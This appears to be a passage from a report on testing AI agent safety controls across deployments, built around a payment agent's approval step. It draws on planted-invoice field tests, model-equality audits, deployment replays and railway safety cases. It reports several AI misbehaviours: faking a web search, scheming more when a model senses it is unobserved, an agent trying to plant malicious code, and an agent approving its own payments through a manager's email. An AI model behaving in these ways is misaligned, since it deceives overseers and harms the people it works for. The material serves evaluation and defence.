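In JHipster, a bad combination of settings always produced a failure, so one test of each combination was enough. A language model may fail only occasionally with the same settings. If a combination lets through one unapproved payment in ten, the tester needs 29 attempts in that setup for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. System prompts are also hard to cover because they are free text, not a short list of options. The tester has to sort them into a few types and hope that the prompts within each type produce similar behavior.

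*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) is the closest equivalent to the JHipster study for AI models. It tested four small models on 1,500 questions about pictures, using five kinds of damage to the picture, such as blur, and five to the question, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. The researchers ran every question under all 400 combinations of picture damage and question damage.

The researchers then looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and with each kind of damage alone. For the two best models, fewer than 0.6% of the tests that combined kinds of damage on these questions failed, but 26% to 29% of the questions failed in at least one combination. When the researchers reran the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so most of the failures were not random.

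With a budget of 25 combinations per question, random selection found 40% to 46% of the vulnerable questions, depending on the model, while covering every pair found 51% to 57%. Covering every pair was much more effective in JHipster, where it found five out of six faults. Many failures here depended on four conditions together, namely the kind and strength of damage to the picture and the kind and strength of damage to the question.

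Testing the strongest damage first found 61% to 68%. Of the questions that the two best models passed in all 25 of the strongest combinations, 11% to 14% still failed in a milder one. An evaluator who tests only the harshest setup should therefore not assume all milder ones are safe.

Starting with the combinations that had caused the most failures in earlier tests worked better than starting with the strongest damage. An order based on the same model's failures on other pictures found 70% to 81% of the vulnerable questions. An order based on other models' failures found 66% to 80%, although for the weakest model its advantage over starting with the strongest damage could be due to chance. These results give evaluators of AI products a good reason to keep detailed records of which settings cause failures in their audits.

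More encouragingly, *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) tested five small models that classify pictures or text, applying one or two kinds of damage at a time, and used the results to predict the models' accuracy under three or four kinds at once. The overall error was less than 7%, and the method required 60% to 80% fewer model runs than testing everything.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Arif and colleagues predicted average accuracy, which can change smoothly as the damage increases. Wan and Wang asked which individual questions fail, and an average can hide those failures. For a control that must stop every unapproved payment, individual failures matter more, so predictions of average performance are not enough.

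Neither study varied deployment settings or tested a safety control, and both used only small models. For now, an evaluator can reasonably use pairs and triples to search for faults in an AI system, but should not call the search effectively exhaustive.

### Dividing the budget

For the payment agent, it makes sense to search for faults first. If the agent has five settings with three options each, 11 of the 243 possible setups are enough to cover every pair. At 29 attempts per setup, the vendor's engineers can run all 319 attempts on copies in their own office. They then fix whatever they find and send the new version to customers.

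The evaluator should draw the random sample only after customers have moved to the new version, because an earlier sample would measure a version they no longer use. Of 100 visits, 80 could go to ordinary companies and 20 to companies with very large transfers, with the companies in each group chosen at random.

During these visits, someone may suggest testing another company with an unusual setup. The evaluator should accept, since a single unapproved payment there would disprove the vendor's claim that such payments never happen. But the evaluator should record that failure in a separate list of known faults. The evaluator chose this company because it seemed likely to fail, so counting its failure in the random sample would make the estimated failure rate too high.

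## Testing the control inside real deployments

After drawing the 100 companies, the evaluator tests whether the office agent's approval step works in each one. A company that knows what the evaluator is looking for may correct its settings the day before, or the evaluator might repair a faulty setting before starting. In either case, the test doesn't measure the deployment the company had been using.

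### A field test, step by step

The steps below are for one customer of the office agent, and the details are invented.

1. Get written permission from the company and from any outside firm whose systems the test will touch. The agreement should name the accounts, set a limit on the total amount, and name a person on each side who can stop the test.
2. Record the configuration before anyone changes it, including the system prompt, the approval setting and every tool that can send money.
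3. Run the same core tests as at every other company. Here, the evaluator puts 20 invented invoices in the agent's inbox, for small and varied amounts payable to an account that the evaluator controls. Nobody at the company has ordered anything from these suppliers.
4. Mix in 20 harmless payments that somebody has properly approved and that should go through.
5. After each attempt, check the bank account as well as the approval log.
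6. Return the money, delete the invented suppliers, and tell the company about any failure the same day.

If the evaluator finds approvals set to "never" in step 2, they should tell the company immediately but still count the result as a failure. The evaluator can test the repaired setting afterwards and report that result separately. They can also run extra tests that suit only one company, such as a payment through an unusual accounting package, and report those separately too.

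The harmless payments reveal a control that simply blocks everything, as the harmless orders do in the Leapfrog test.

Step 5 is easy to skip, since the approval log is right there and already lists what the control did. Suppose the 20 invented invoices turn out like this:

| | Money left the account | Money stayed |
|---|---|---|
| An approval request appeared | 3 (somebody clicked "approve" without checking) | 11 (the control worked) |
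| No request appeared | 4 (the payment took an unwatched route) | 2 (the bank was offline) |

Two of the 20 attempts were made while the bank was offline and didn't test anything, so the evaluator should repeat them or leave them out instead of reporting 14 approval requests out of 20, or 70%. Of the other 18 payments, 4 left the account without anyone's approval, which breaks the vendor's promise. The company lost money on 7 of the 18, because its staff also approved 3 invoices for goods that nobody had ordered. Both figures are worth reporting because the vendor can fix the unwatched route, while the careless approvals may call for fewer and clearer requests.

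Asking for permission also warns the company, so the evaluator has to limit how the company can use the warning. The permission can cover three months, and the evaluator can choose the day. Only one or two people at the company need to know about the test, and they shouldn't see the invoices in advance. Companies that talk to each other can receive different invoices of equal difficulty. The vendor may also have a history of each customer's settings. If a company turned on approvals two days after the invitation arrived, the evaluator should report the earlier setting too, because it is probably closer to what companies that received no invitation use.

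Staff who approve payments won't know that some of the invoices are fake, so the company should agree beforehand not to discipline anyone who approves a fake one.

### Checking which model is running

A company can follow the vendor's manual exactly and still run a different model from the one the vendor tested, because the hosting company may have compressed or replaced it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for such changes by comparing two samples of answers.

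The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the hosting company's service. Models vary their answers, so the tester collects about ten answers to each prompt from each source. The similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. Then

distance = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

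If both sources run the same model in the same way, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the tester can pool the answers to each prompt, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. A real distance larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones is good evidence that the sources differ.

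In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that did not match the published weights at either of two standard precisions. The other 20 may also have been altered, because in simulations with known changes, such as compression or a hidden watermark, the test typically detected about 77% of them.

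As in the audit of DeepSeek V3, a failed test doesn't show why the answers differ. A large distance also doesn't always mean worse answers, since distance and loss of accuracy were only moderately correlated on a programming test.

Later methods deal with hosts that could cheat by recognizing the test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic and needs only one answer to each. The test scores how typical each answer is of the claimed model, then ranks it by that score among answers from a trusted copy. If the models match, every rank is equally likely.

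Honest hosts can also fail such tests, because many add their own system prompt. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with added system prompts, the method of Gao and colleagues wrongly rejected the genuine model in 67% of cases and the ranking method did so in 53%. The paper's own method offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks. This method was wrong in 7% of cases.

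A host could also save money by sending only one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that remain odd after allowing for the settings an honest host might use. With 200 requests, it detected this substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, but never detected it in one of the other three. It wrongly flagged honest hosts no more than 6.9% of the time.

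Perhaps the cheapest check is to ask repeatedly for a random number between 1 and 100, because the most frequent answers differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, collected such one-word answers from 165 models for less than $35 in total. The error rate was 7.3% at the threshold where false alarms and misses were equally common.

All of these methods treat the host as a black box. A cooperative host can offer stronger evidence. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu et al., 2026), the host proves cryptographically that it ran the right computation on a small share of requests, which reduces the service's capacity by less than 1%.

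### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, publishes a test for the companies that host them. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had complained about strange benchmark scores, many of which came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot began enforcing the right settings on its own service, but then found that other hosts' results often differed from its own for less obvious reasons.

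The Kimi Vendor Verifier first checks that a host enforces the required settings, and a host that fails this check is not tested further. The remaining tests cover reading text in images, answering questions about pictures, solving competition mathematics, calling tools and programming. The mathematics problems need very long answers, which can reveal damage from compression that doesn't show up in short ones. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot also plans a public leaderboard so that users can see the results before choosing a host.

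This is more useful to a customer than a verdict of "same" or "different", because it shows which abilities have got worse. But none of the tests measures whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A host could match Moonshot's scores on all of them and still serve a model that refuses such requests less often.

### Why a matching model does not prove a working control

A model that works correctly in one serving program can fail in another, even with the same weights. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that a developer's first results were "broken" when he loaded the published weights of Kimi K2 into vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls in a test without a formatting error.

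The office agent's approval step is outside the model, so all 600 companies where the control fails could pass an equality test. A method that ignores system prompts, like the one from Wang and colleagues, could also confirm the model's identity but miss a company's system prompt that tells the agent not to bother staff with approvals.

The check is still worth a dollar. If a company's model doesn't match, the vendor's earlier results on trained refusals may not apply to it, so the evaluator knows to repeat those tests.

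### Replaying real use before a release

Planted invoices show whether the control stops an unapproved payment, but not how often the agent would attempt one in an ordinary week. To estimate rates like this before releasing a new model, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI replay real conversations. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
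2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grading method for each kind of misbehavior and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the programming agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file. These exclusions leave a large and useful sample for a consumer chatbot, but they would remove almost all the conversations that matter to the office-agent vendor, whose customers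 are businesses that send invoices as attachments.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with results from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real conversations chosen because they had led earlier models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of one type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

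The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time, though 13 cases is a small sample. Three of the five concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts on that subject, so those prompts couldn't show which model was worse. They predicted no change, but the rate in real use changed by a factor of between 2.5 and 18.

A forecast that assumes every rate will stay where it was for the previous model takes far less work and did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but less accurate in 6 of the 9 where it changed less. So the simulation is most useful when a new model behaves very differently from the last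 one, which developers can't know in advance.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a large fall when the rate more than tripled. The method was better at discovering the behavior. The researchers went back to the earlier release in which it first appeared and found that their automatic search of simulated replies would have found it before launch.

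### Why the test environment caused the largest errors

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations have changed since the sample was taken, or because the test environment differs from the real service. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues took conversations from GPT-5.4's real use and replayed them with the same model. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any remaining error in the forecast had to come from the environment or chance.

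Although OpenAI used the right model and real users' messages, most of the largest errors remained. The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21, compared with about 2.5 if the test environment had been perfect. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since corrected.

Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on the outside world. If an agent read a file, the replay needs that file as it was that day. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' replies. It had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, and a database of earlier tool replies, as well as read-only access to some network services.

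The experiment covered about 120,000 recordings of OpenAI employees using Codex. Another model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The office-agent vendor could build a pretend bank in the same way, with each company's balance, suppliers and past payments. Tests with a pretend bank that approves everything instantly would not reveal any problem that begins with a delayed reply.

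### What public conversations can replace

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a developer's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to older models and agreed to have their conversations published.

Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations for each new model were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. They correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough for a rough comparison of ordinary chatbots, including those from different companies. However, the researchers checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT, and WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. Whether public data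 can replace private logs for agents that use tools remains untested.

Neither source is much help with very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. An evaluator worried about a rare but expensive payment still has to plant one.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. It matters most for controls that depend on the model's choices, such as a trained refusal or an instruction to ask before paying. An approval step written in ordinary code handles a test payment like any other, unless somebody has programmed it to detect tests, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests.

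*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how test results could mislead. If a model schemes in 5% of tests it can recognize as tests, but 25% of the time in real use, the tests would support a claim that it schemes at most 10% of the time. That claim would be false in real use.

To measure how differently a model behaves in test-like and realistic situations, the evaluator has to score the two kinds of situation separately and subtract one result from the other. Averaging all the results together can't reveal the difference, however many tests are run. A model that behaves well in every test-like situation and badly in every realistic one scores 50% on an even mixture of the two, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both.

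Models can easily recognize ordinary safety tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behavior and asked it whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Replays avoid most of these clues because the messages come from real users.

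A second way to measure awareness is to count how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 did so in its written reasoning in 26.8% of tests for scheming and 0.018% of real conversations. This measure can miss a lot, since a model may recognize a test and not mention it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same comparison and warns that silence is not evidence that a model is unaware.

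### Clues from the surroundings and clues from the task

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separated two sources of awareness. The researchers built a close imitation of the programming agent Claude Code by studying the messages it exchanges with Anthropic's servers. When they ran ordinary programming tasks in the imitation, models could hardly distinguish the results from real use, and the best model was right 62% of the time.

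The models could still pick out the tests that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. The task itself was the clue, and making the surroundings more realistic can't remove it. Souly and colleagues point out that this does no harm if the same tasks also occur in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. But many of the most dangerous situations have not yet occurred in real use.

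Payment tests are easier to disguise because the agent pays invoices every day. Test invoices with varied amounts and ordinary-looking suppliers, mixed with genuine bills, should give it little reason for suspicion, whereas twenty invoices for exactly $1 from unknown suppliers would look odd.

Evaluators can also make scenarios more realistic automatically. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had a copy of the tested model criticize each step of a simulated scenario, then continued with the version it rated most realistic. The share of comparisons in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the test as more realistic than a real conversation rose from 10% to 26%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it rose from 2% to 7%. Both results are still well below the 50% expected if a model couldn't distinguish the test from real use.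 In a separate experiment on programming tasks, running the test inside real agent software raised Sonnet's figure from 9% to 21%.

Making the scenarios more realistic also made them drift from what the evaluators had set out to test, and using the same computing power for longer tests instead uncovered more worrying behavior. Evaluators may reasonably prefer the longer, less realistic tests for finding faults, but they need the realism to estimate how often faults occur.

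It is less clear how much awareness changes what models do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes conflicting results. In one study, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, while in another it had at most small effects on open models' answers. The evaluator can check this for the control by running the same cases both as an obvious test and in a realistic form. If the results differ, those from the realistic form are the better guide to real use.

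### Choosing between live tests, clones and replays

An evaluator can test a company's running agent, test a copy of it, or replay its past work. The copy, called a cloned deployment, has the company's settings, prompts and tools but is connected to a pretend bank.

| Method | Realism | Cost | Danger to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live test | Highest, because the settings, staff and bank are real | High at each company: permission, staff time and cleaning up | Real payments and e-mails can reach outsiders |
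| Cloned deployment | Real settings, but imitation tools and usually no real staff | Expensive to build, cheap to repeat | Low if the clone has no connection to the outside |
| Replay | Real requests, but imitation tools, and often only the next reply | Cheap per attempt once the logs exist | Low for actions; the logs may contain private information |

The danger in the last column has already arisen in practice. In July 2026, an AI agent in a test with open internet access tried to get malicious code into a real software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI examined the causes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

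For the office agent, most attempts should run in a clone, especially those that involve large sums or try to trick the agent. The clone should have no working bank login and no way to send e-mail outside the test. Replaying past work in the same clone can show how often the agent tries to pay without approval when nobody is provoking it.

The evaluator still needs to attempt a few small payments to their own account in each company's live system, because the clone may lack something that nobody thought to copy. If the clone stops a payment that the live system lets through, the evaluator should report the live result for that company and find out what the clone was missing before relying on the clone's other results.

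## Making the result hold for each deployment over time

The manager of a building firm that uses the office agent wants to know whether the agent can pay someone from the firm's account without approval, now or a year from now. An average over 2,000 companies is of little use for answering that.

### From a population to one company

Suppose the control works in 1,400 of the 2,000 companies. If the manager knows nothing else, 70% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that it works at the firm. But in the stratified sampling example, it worked in 140 of the 700 companies with an accounting package and in 1,260 of the 1,300 without one. Once the manager checks whether the firm has connected an accounting package, the estimate becomes 20% if it has and 97% if it hasn't.

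The evaluator can do better by finding out why the control fails. Suppose every failure happens because a tool can send money without going through the approval step. That tool is the accounting package in 560 companies and a payroll service in the other 40. A useful application condition is then "every tool that can send money goes through the approval step". This condition covers the payroll services without excluding the 140 companies whose accounting packages cause no problem.

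A condition found this way fits the failures that suggested it, so the evaluator should test it on a new random sample of companies that meet it. Some companies will also believe they meet the condition when they don't. Let r be the failure rate where the condition really holds, and v the share of companies claiming to meet it that really do. If the control always fails where the condition is broken, the chance of failure at a company that claims to meet it is

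vr + (1 − v).

With r at 5% and v at 90%, the total is 14.5%. Reducing r to 1% takes about five times as many test visits and lowers the total to 10.9%, while raising v to 99% lowers it to 6.0%. Once the conditions are known, spending money on making sure companies keep to them can therefore do more good than spending it on further tests.

### How railways pass conditions down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. EN 50129, the European standard for railway signaling electronics, divides the argument into three levels, which RAIB's *Cambrian Coast line* (2019), an accident report from the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes:

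- A generic product safety case argues that a reusable product meets a safety target.
- A generic application safety case argues that a collection of products meets a target for one type of use.
- A specific application safety case covers a single installation, with one part on its design and another on what the engineers physically built.

Application conditions connect the levels. According to O'Sullivan's *Checklist for evaluation of a Project Safety Case*, the Irish rail regulator requires a project to show that it fulfills each condition from the safety cases it relies on, or to carry that condition forward into its own list for the next party to address. Only the specific application safety case can support approval to put the system into service.

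The newest edition of the standard, BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), keeps this division. One country's railways can accept another's approval of a generic product or application, but the standard does not aim for them to accept approvals of individual installations.

For the office agent, the vendor would write the product safety case. A reseller with a package for building firms would write the application safety case, and each firm would need a short safety case of its own. If the vendor requires approvals to be on, the reseller can meet that condition by turning them on. The reseller can't see which other programs have the firm's bank login, so it passes any condition about that on to the firm.

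### A check that could not reveal the fault

The signaling system on the Cambrian lines in Wales sends speed limits to the trains. One evening in October 2017, a signaling computer restarted without loading the temporary speed restrictions, according to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019). The railway relied on a safety check that could not work, so four trains ran without the restrictions the next morning. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30, though no accident followed.

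The designer, Ansaldo STS, had relied on signalers to check that the restrictions appeared on their screen. But one part of the software supplied the data for both the trains and the screen, and when it failed, the screen kept showing old information, including the restrictions. Even a signaler who did the check perfectly would have noticed nothing wrong. The computer restarted automatically in this way 10 to 12 times a year.

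The product that handled the restrictions had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo had developed it for a project in France whose client had not asked for one. It justified the Welsh version by analyzing how it differed from the French version. RAIB concludes that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the fault. Ansaldo, by then part of Hitachi, replied that nobody could have written one for a product based on commercial hardware and software.

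RAIB recommended a technical solution that makes the signalers' check unnecessary. The office-agent vendor could easily repeat the mistake with a status page that displays "approvals on" based only on a settings file. Attempting a payment and checking the bank statement gives independent evidence of whether approvals are working.

### Components built for an unknown vehicle

Car suppliers often design a component before they know which vehicle it will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". Guidance from ZVEI, a German industry association, explains how suppliers and carmakers divide the work.

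The supplier writes a safety manual that states its assumptions about what the vehicle will require of the component and what the surrounding system will do for it. The integrator, the company that builds the component into a larger system, then checks that the assumed requirements match the real ones and that the vehicle satisfies the "assumptions of use". If they don't match, the integrator has to add other safety measures or choose another component.

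*Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a manual by the chip maker Microchip, tells the integrator to verify and fulfill every assumption. ZVEI warns that buyers can easily overlook the effort this takes.

Adding another measure is useful for the office agent too. A firm that cannot connect its accounting package to the approval step can ask its bank to require a person's approval for every payment. ISO 26262 also allows functions that a vehicle doesn't need if the integrator can make sure they stay off. A firm that never pays in batches should likewise confirm that the agent can't make batch payments.

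Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write such assumptions as contracts in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*. A strong contract ⟨A, G⟩ has assumptions A that must hold in every use of the component, and the component then guarantees G. A weak contract ⟨B, H⟩ adds a guarantee H that applies only where both A and B hold. The researchers demonstrate the method on a controller that positions the lifting arms of two construction machines.

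For the office agent, A could be "approvals are on" and G "the bank tool never pays without a recorded approval". B could be "the agent has no other way to send money" and H "the agent never pays without a recorded approval". If a firm connects an accounting package that can also send money, B is false and H is no longer guaranteed. G still holds, so the manager knows that payments through the bank tool are still protected.

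### What AI safety cases say about scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for the most capable AI systems, asks the developer to describe the system and how people will access it. It also asks the developer to list which later changes the safety case covers and which require an updated one, along with any expiry date, assumptions and excluded uses.

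Their illustrative safety case allows for the model becoming more capable after release, covering a year of expected gains from better prompts and scaffolds, plus some further training. Once the gains exceed this allowance, the developer has to prepare a new safety case.

This allowance suits the argument in their example, that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. It would not be enough for a safety case that depends on an approval step, because connecting an accounting package can remove that protection without making the model more capable. Buhl and colleagues recognize that open-ended use makes it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario, and suggest that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release.

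Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize this field for concentrating on the decision to deploy. They argue that in aerospace, engineering decisions made throughout development make a system safe to deploy, and tests are only one part of the argument. A safety case should accompany a system from early design until it is retired. Buhl and colleagues agree that a safety case should be a living document, but Feakins and colleagues find that Buhl's group and others say little about how to maintain one.

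The criticism matters for the office agent because customers make many of the choices that affect its safety after they buy it. Even a maintained safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise for approving whatever the developer has built. The Cambrian system had a safety case that several organizations had reviewed. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

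### A short safety case for the payment agent

The vendor in this invented example claims that, among companies meeting four conditions, at most 5% have a control that lets through a tenth or more of unapproved payments. As evidence, the evaluator attempted 20 unapproved payments at each of 67 randomly sampled companies that met the conditions, and none got through. A sample of 59 would have been enough if 20 attempts always revealed a fault of that size, but 20 attempts miss such a fault about one time in eight.

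| Condition | How to check it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs a tested version of the agent and its model | The agent compares its version with the vendor's list at start-up and after each update | The agent prepares payments, but a person has to send them |
| Approvals are on for every payment | The vendor locks the setting, and a monthly test payment confirms it | The agent stops paying and alerts the vendor |
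| Every tool that can send money goes through the approval step | The agent checks each tool when someone connects it; the company compares bank statements with approvals every month | The agent loses access to that tool |
| The agent cannot use the login of anyone who approves payments | A manager confirms this every three months | The manager changes the password and reviews recent approvals |

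The last condition is easy to forget. An agent that can read a manager's e-mail may be able to open the approval request and click "approve", and the log would then show a properly approved payment.

When a condition breaks, the vendor's evidence no longer applies to the company until somebody restores the condition or adds another protection. The break does not prove that money has gone missing, but the company should look through recent payments, because the condition may have failed weeks before anyone noticed.

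Each condition should be specific enough for two people to agree on whether a company meets it. "Configure the agent securely" is too vague. The list should also be short, since a manager given 60 conditions will probably not check them all.

### Getting companies to keep the conditions

**Written instructions** are the easiest way to enforce a condition and probably the weakest. Owners of exposed Ollama machines rarely upgraded outdated versions, and buyers of certified security products may never see the instructions for the certified configuration. Instructions are still necessary for conditions that software can't detect, such as a password written on a sticky note.

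**Safe defaults** protect people who never open the settings, but people change defaults that slow down their daily work, as many users of Claude Code did with its permission prompts.

Start-up checks can catch a bad setting no matter who changed it, but they can be too easy to pass. One version of OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" as an access token. The agent should also repeat the checks whenever somebody connects a new tool, because an office agent may run for months without restarting.

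**Locked settings** are the most reliable option for whatever they cover, but also the least flexible. Hospitals insisted on choosing their own prescription alerts, partly to avoid alert fatigue. If the office agent asks for approval 400 times a month, staff may stop reading the requests or move the payments to another program.

The vendor could instead lock a minimum level of control. It might let a company exempt payments under $50 to existing suppliers, up to $500 a day, but not turn approvals off. The vendor then has to exclude those payments from its claim, and the evaluator also has to test the limits, for example by splitting a $900 invoice into 20 payments of $45.

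These examples come from different products and users, so they don't measure how much better one method is than another. For the office agent, it makes sense to lock the few settings the control depends on, check the connected tools automatically, and let customers change everything else.

### Which changes need a new test

A company can't repeat the whole evaluation every time someone edits a prompt, but it needs a new test when a change could affect something the safety case relies on.

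| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A company connects a new payment tool | Payment attempts through that tool, at that company |
| The vendor rewrites the approval step | The search for bad combinations of settings, then a new random sample of companies |
| The vendor or host changes the model | Tests of trained refusals and of how often the agent tries to pay without approval, plus a few attempts on the approval step |
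| A company rewrites its system prompt | The core attempts, if the approval rule is in the prompt; a few attempts otherwise |
| A company changes the color of the approval button | Nothing |

Šljivo and colleagues have a similar rule for contracts. After a change to a component or the system's design, engineers should reassess all the component's contracts. If they only add an assumption to a contract, they can limit the reassessment to contracts about the same kind of behavior, such as timing.

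Some conditions stop holding even when no one decides to change anything. An inbox that held 200 e-mails during the test may hold 40,000 two years later. The safety case should therefore state the tested range and expire after a set period, perhaps one year.

A model that learns from its users would need more frequent checks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant whose users occasionally object when it refuses a request. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, even though nobody has attacked it. One proposed remedy is to set a limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state and automatically re-evaluate it when it exceeds that limit. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how to set the limit.

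The vendor should also tell existing customers about changes it makes for new ones. After Ansaldo supplied the Cambrian system, the French project changed its design so that another computer kept the speed restrictions through a restart. This happened to remove the danger in France. Ansaldo did not consider making the same change in Wales because it believed the signalers' screen was reliable.

### How Europe tests cars already on the road

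European regulators approve a type of car before its maker can sell it, then test cars that customers have been driving. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Regulation amending Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1151* (2022), a draft of the detailed rules, groups similar cars into families. The manufacturer must test each family at least every two years. Each year, the authority that approved the cars also tests at least 5% of a manufacturer's families, or at least two, in the laboratory and on the road.

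The authority chooses families mainly by risk, based on warranty claims, repairs and signs of high emissions in ordinary traffic, such as readings from roadside sensors. It may also choose families at random, which makes its choices harder for a manufacturer to predict. Euro 7, the European Union's newest regulation on vehicle emissions, adds that authorities should treat well-supported complaints from the public as a risk factor.

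The JRC, the European Commission's research center, ranks families for a related set of checks by combining the probability of a deviation with its severity. It bases the probability level on the number of new cars in the family. An evaluator of the office agent could use a similar ranking to decide which configurations to examine first.

The draft requires at least three cars per family for a pass and allows no more than ten in total. If no car fails, a sample of three rules out only failure rates above 63%, at 95% confidence, and a sample of ten only rates above 26%. Such small samples can reveal a design fault shared by the whole family but will usually miss a fault that affects one car in 20. This is more acceptable for cars than for office agents, because cars in a family leave the factory with similar parts and owners rarely reconfigure them.

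The rules also make it hard to hide a bad result. Testers must announce a series before it starts and report every test, including invalid ones. They can't open a second series for the same family and type of test while the first is unfinished.

The authority tests only cars that owners have maintained and used properly, excluding any with signs of tampering, the wrong fuel, or a warning that the driver ignored. These exclusions work like application conditions. They make the result a fair test of the manufacturer's design, but not a measure of how much the whole fleet pollutes. The office-agent vendor could similarly test only companies that meet its conditions, as long as it also reports how many don't.

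The Euro 7 requirements took effect for new types of car on 29 November 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) makes the manufacturer responsible for keeping road emissions within the limits throughout the car's defined lifetime. It also provides for screening tests to catch cars that detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's did. Authorities should vary these tests and compare the results with special thresholds instead of the ordinary emission limits.

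### Should the developer or the deployer test?

A developer knows how the product works and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Buhl and colleagues make a similar argument for placing the burden of proof on developers of frontier AI, who have more information and expertise than regulators. Many customers know even less than regulators. Network Rail, which runs Britain's main railway network, hired experienced contractors and set up expert groups for the Cambrian project, but RAIB believes it probably still lacked the experience to examine the product's detailed requirements properly. A building firm with ten employees would be even less able to do so.

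Developers can also test a range of simulated deployments themselves. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on reworded requests and in invented work settings. Safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers counted only the worst result for each request instead of the average. Part of that drop may be due to chance, because taking the worst of several results lowers a score even if the results differ only by luck.

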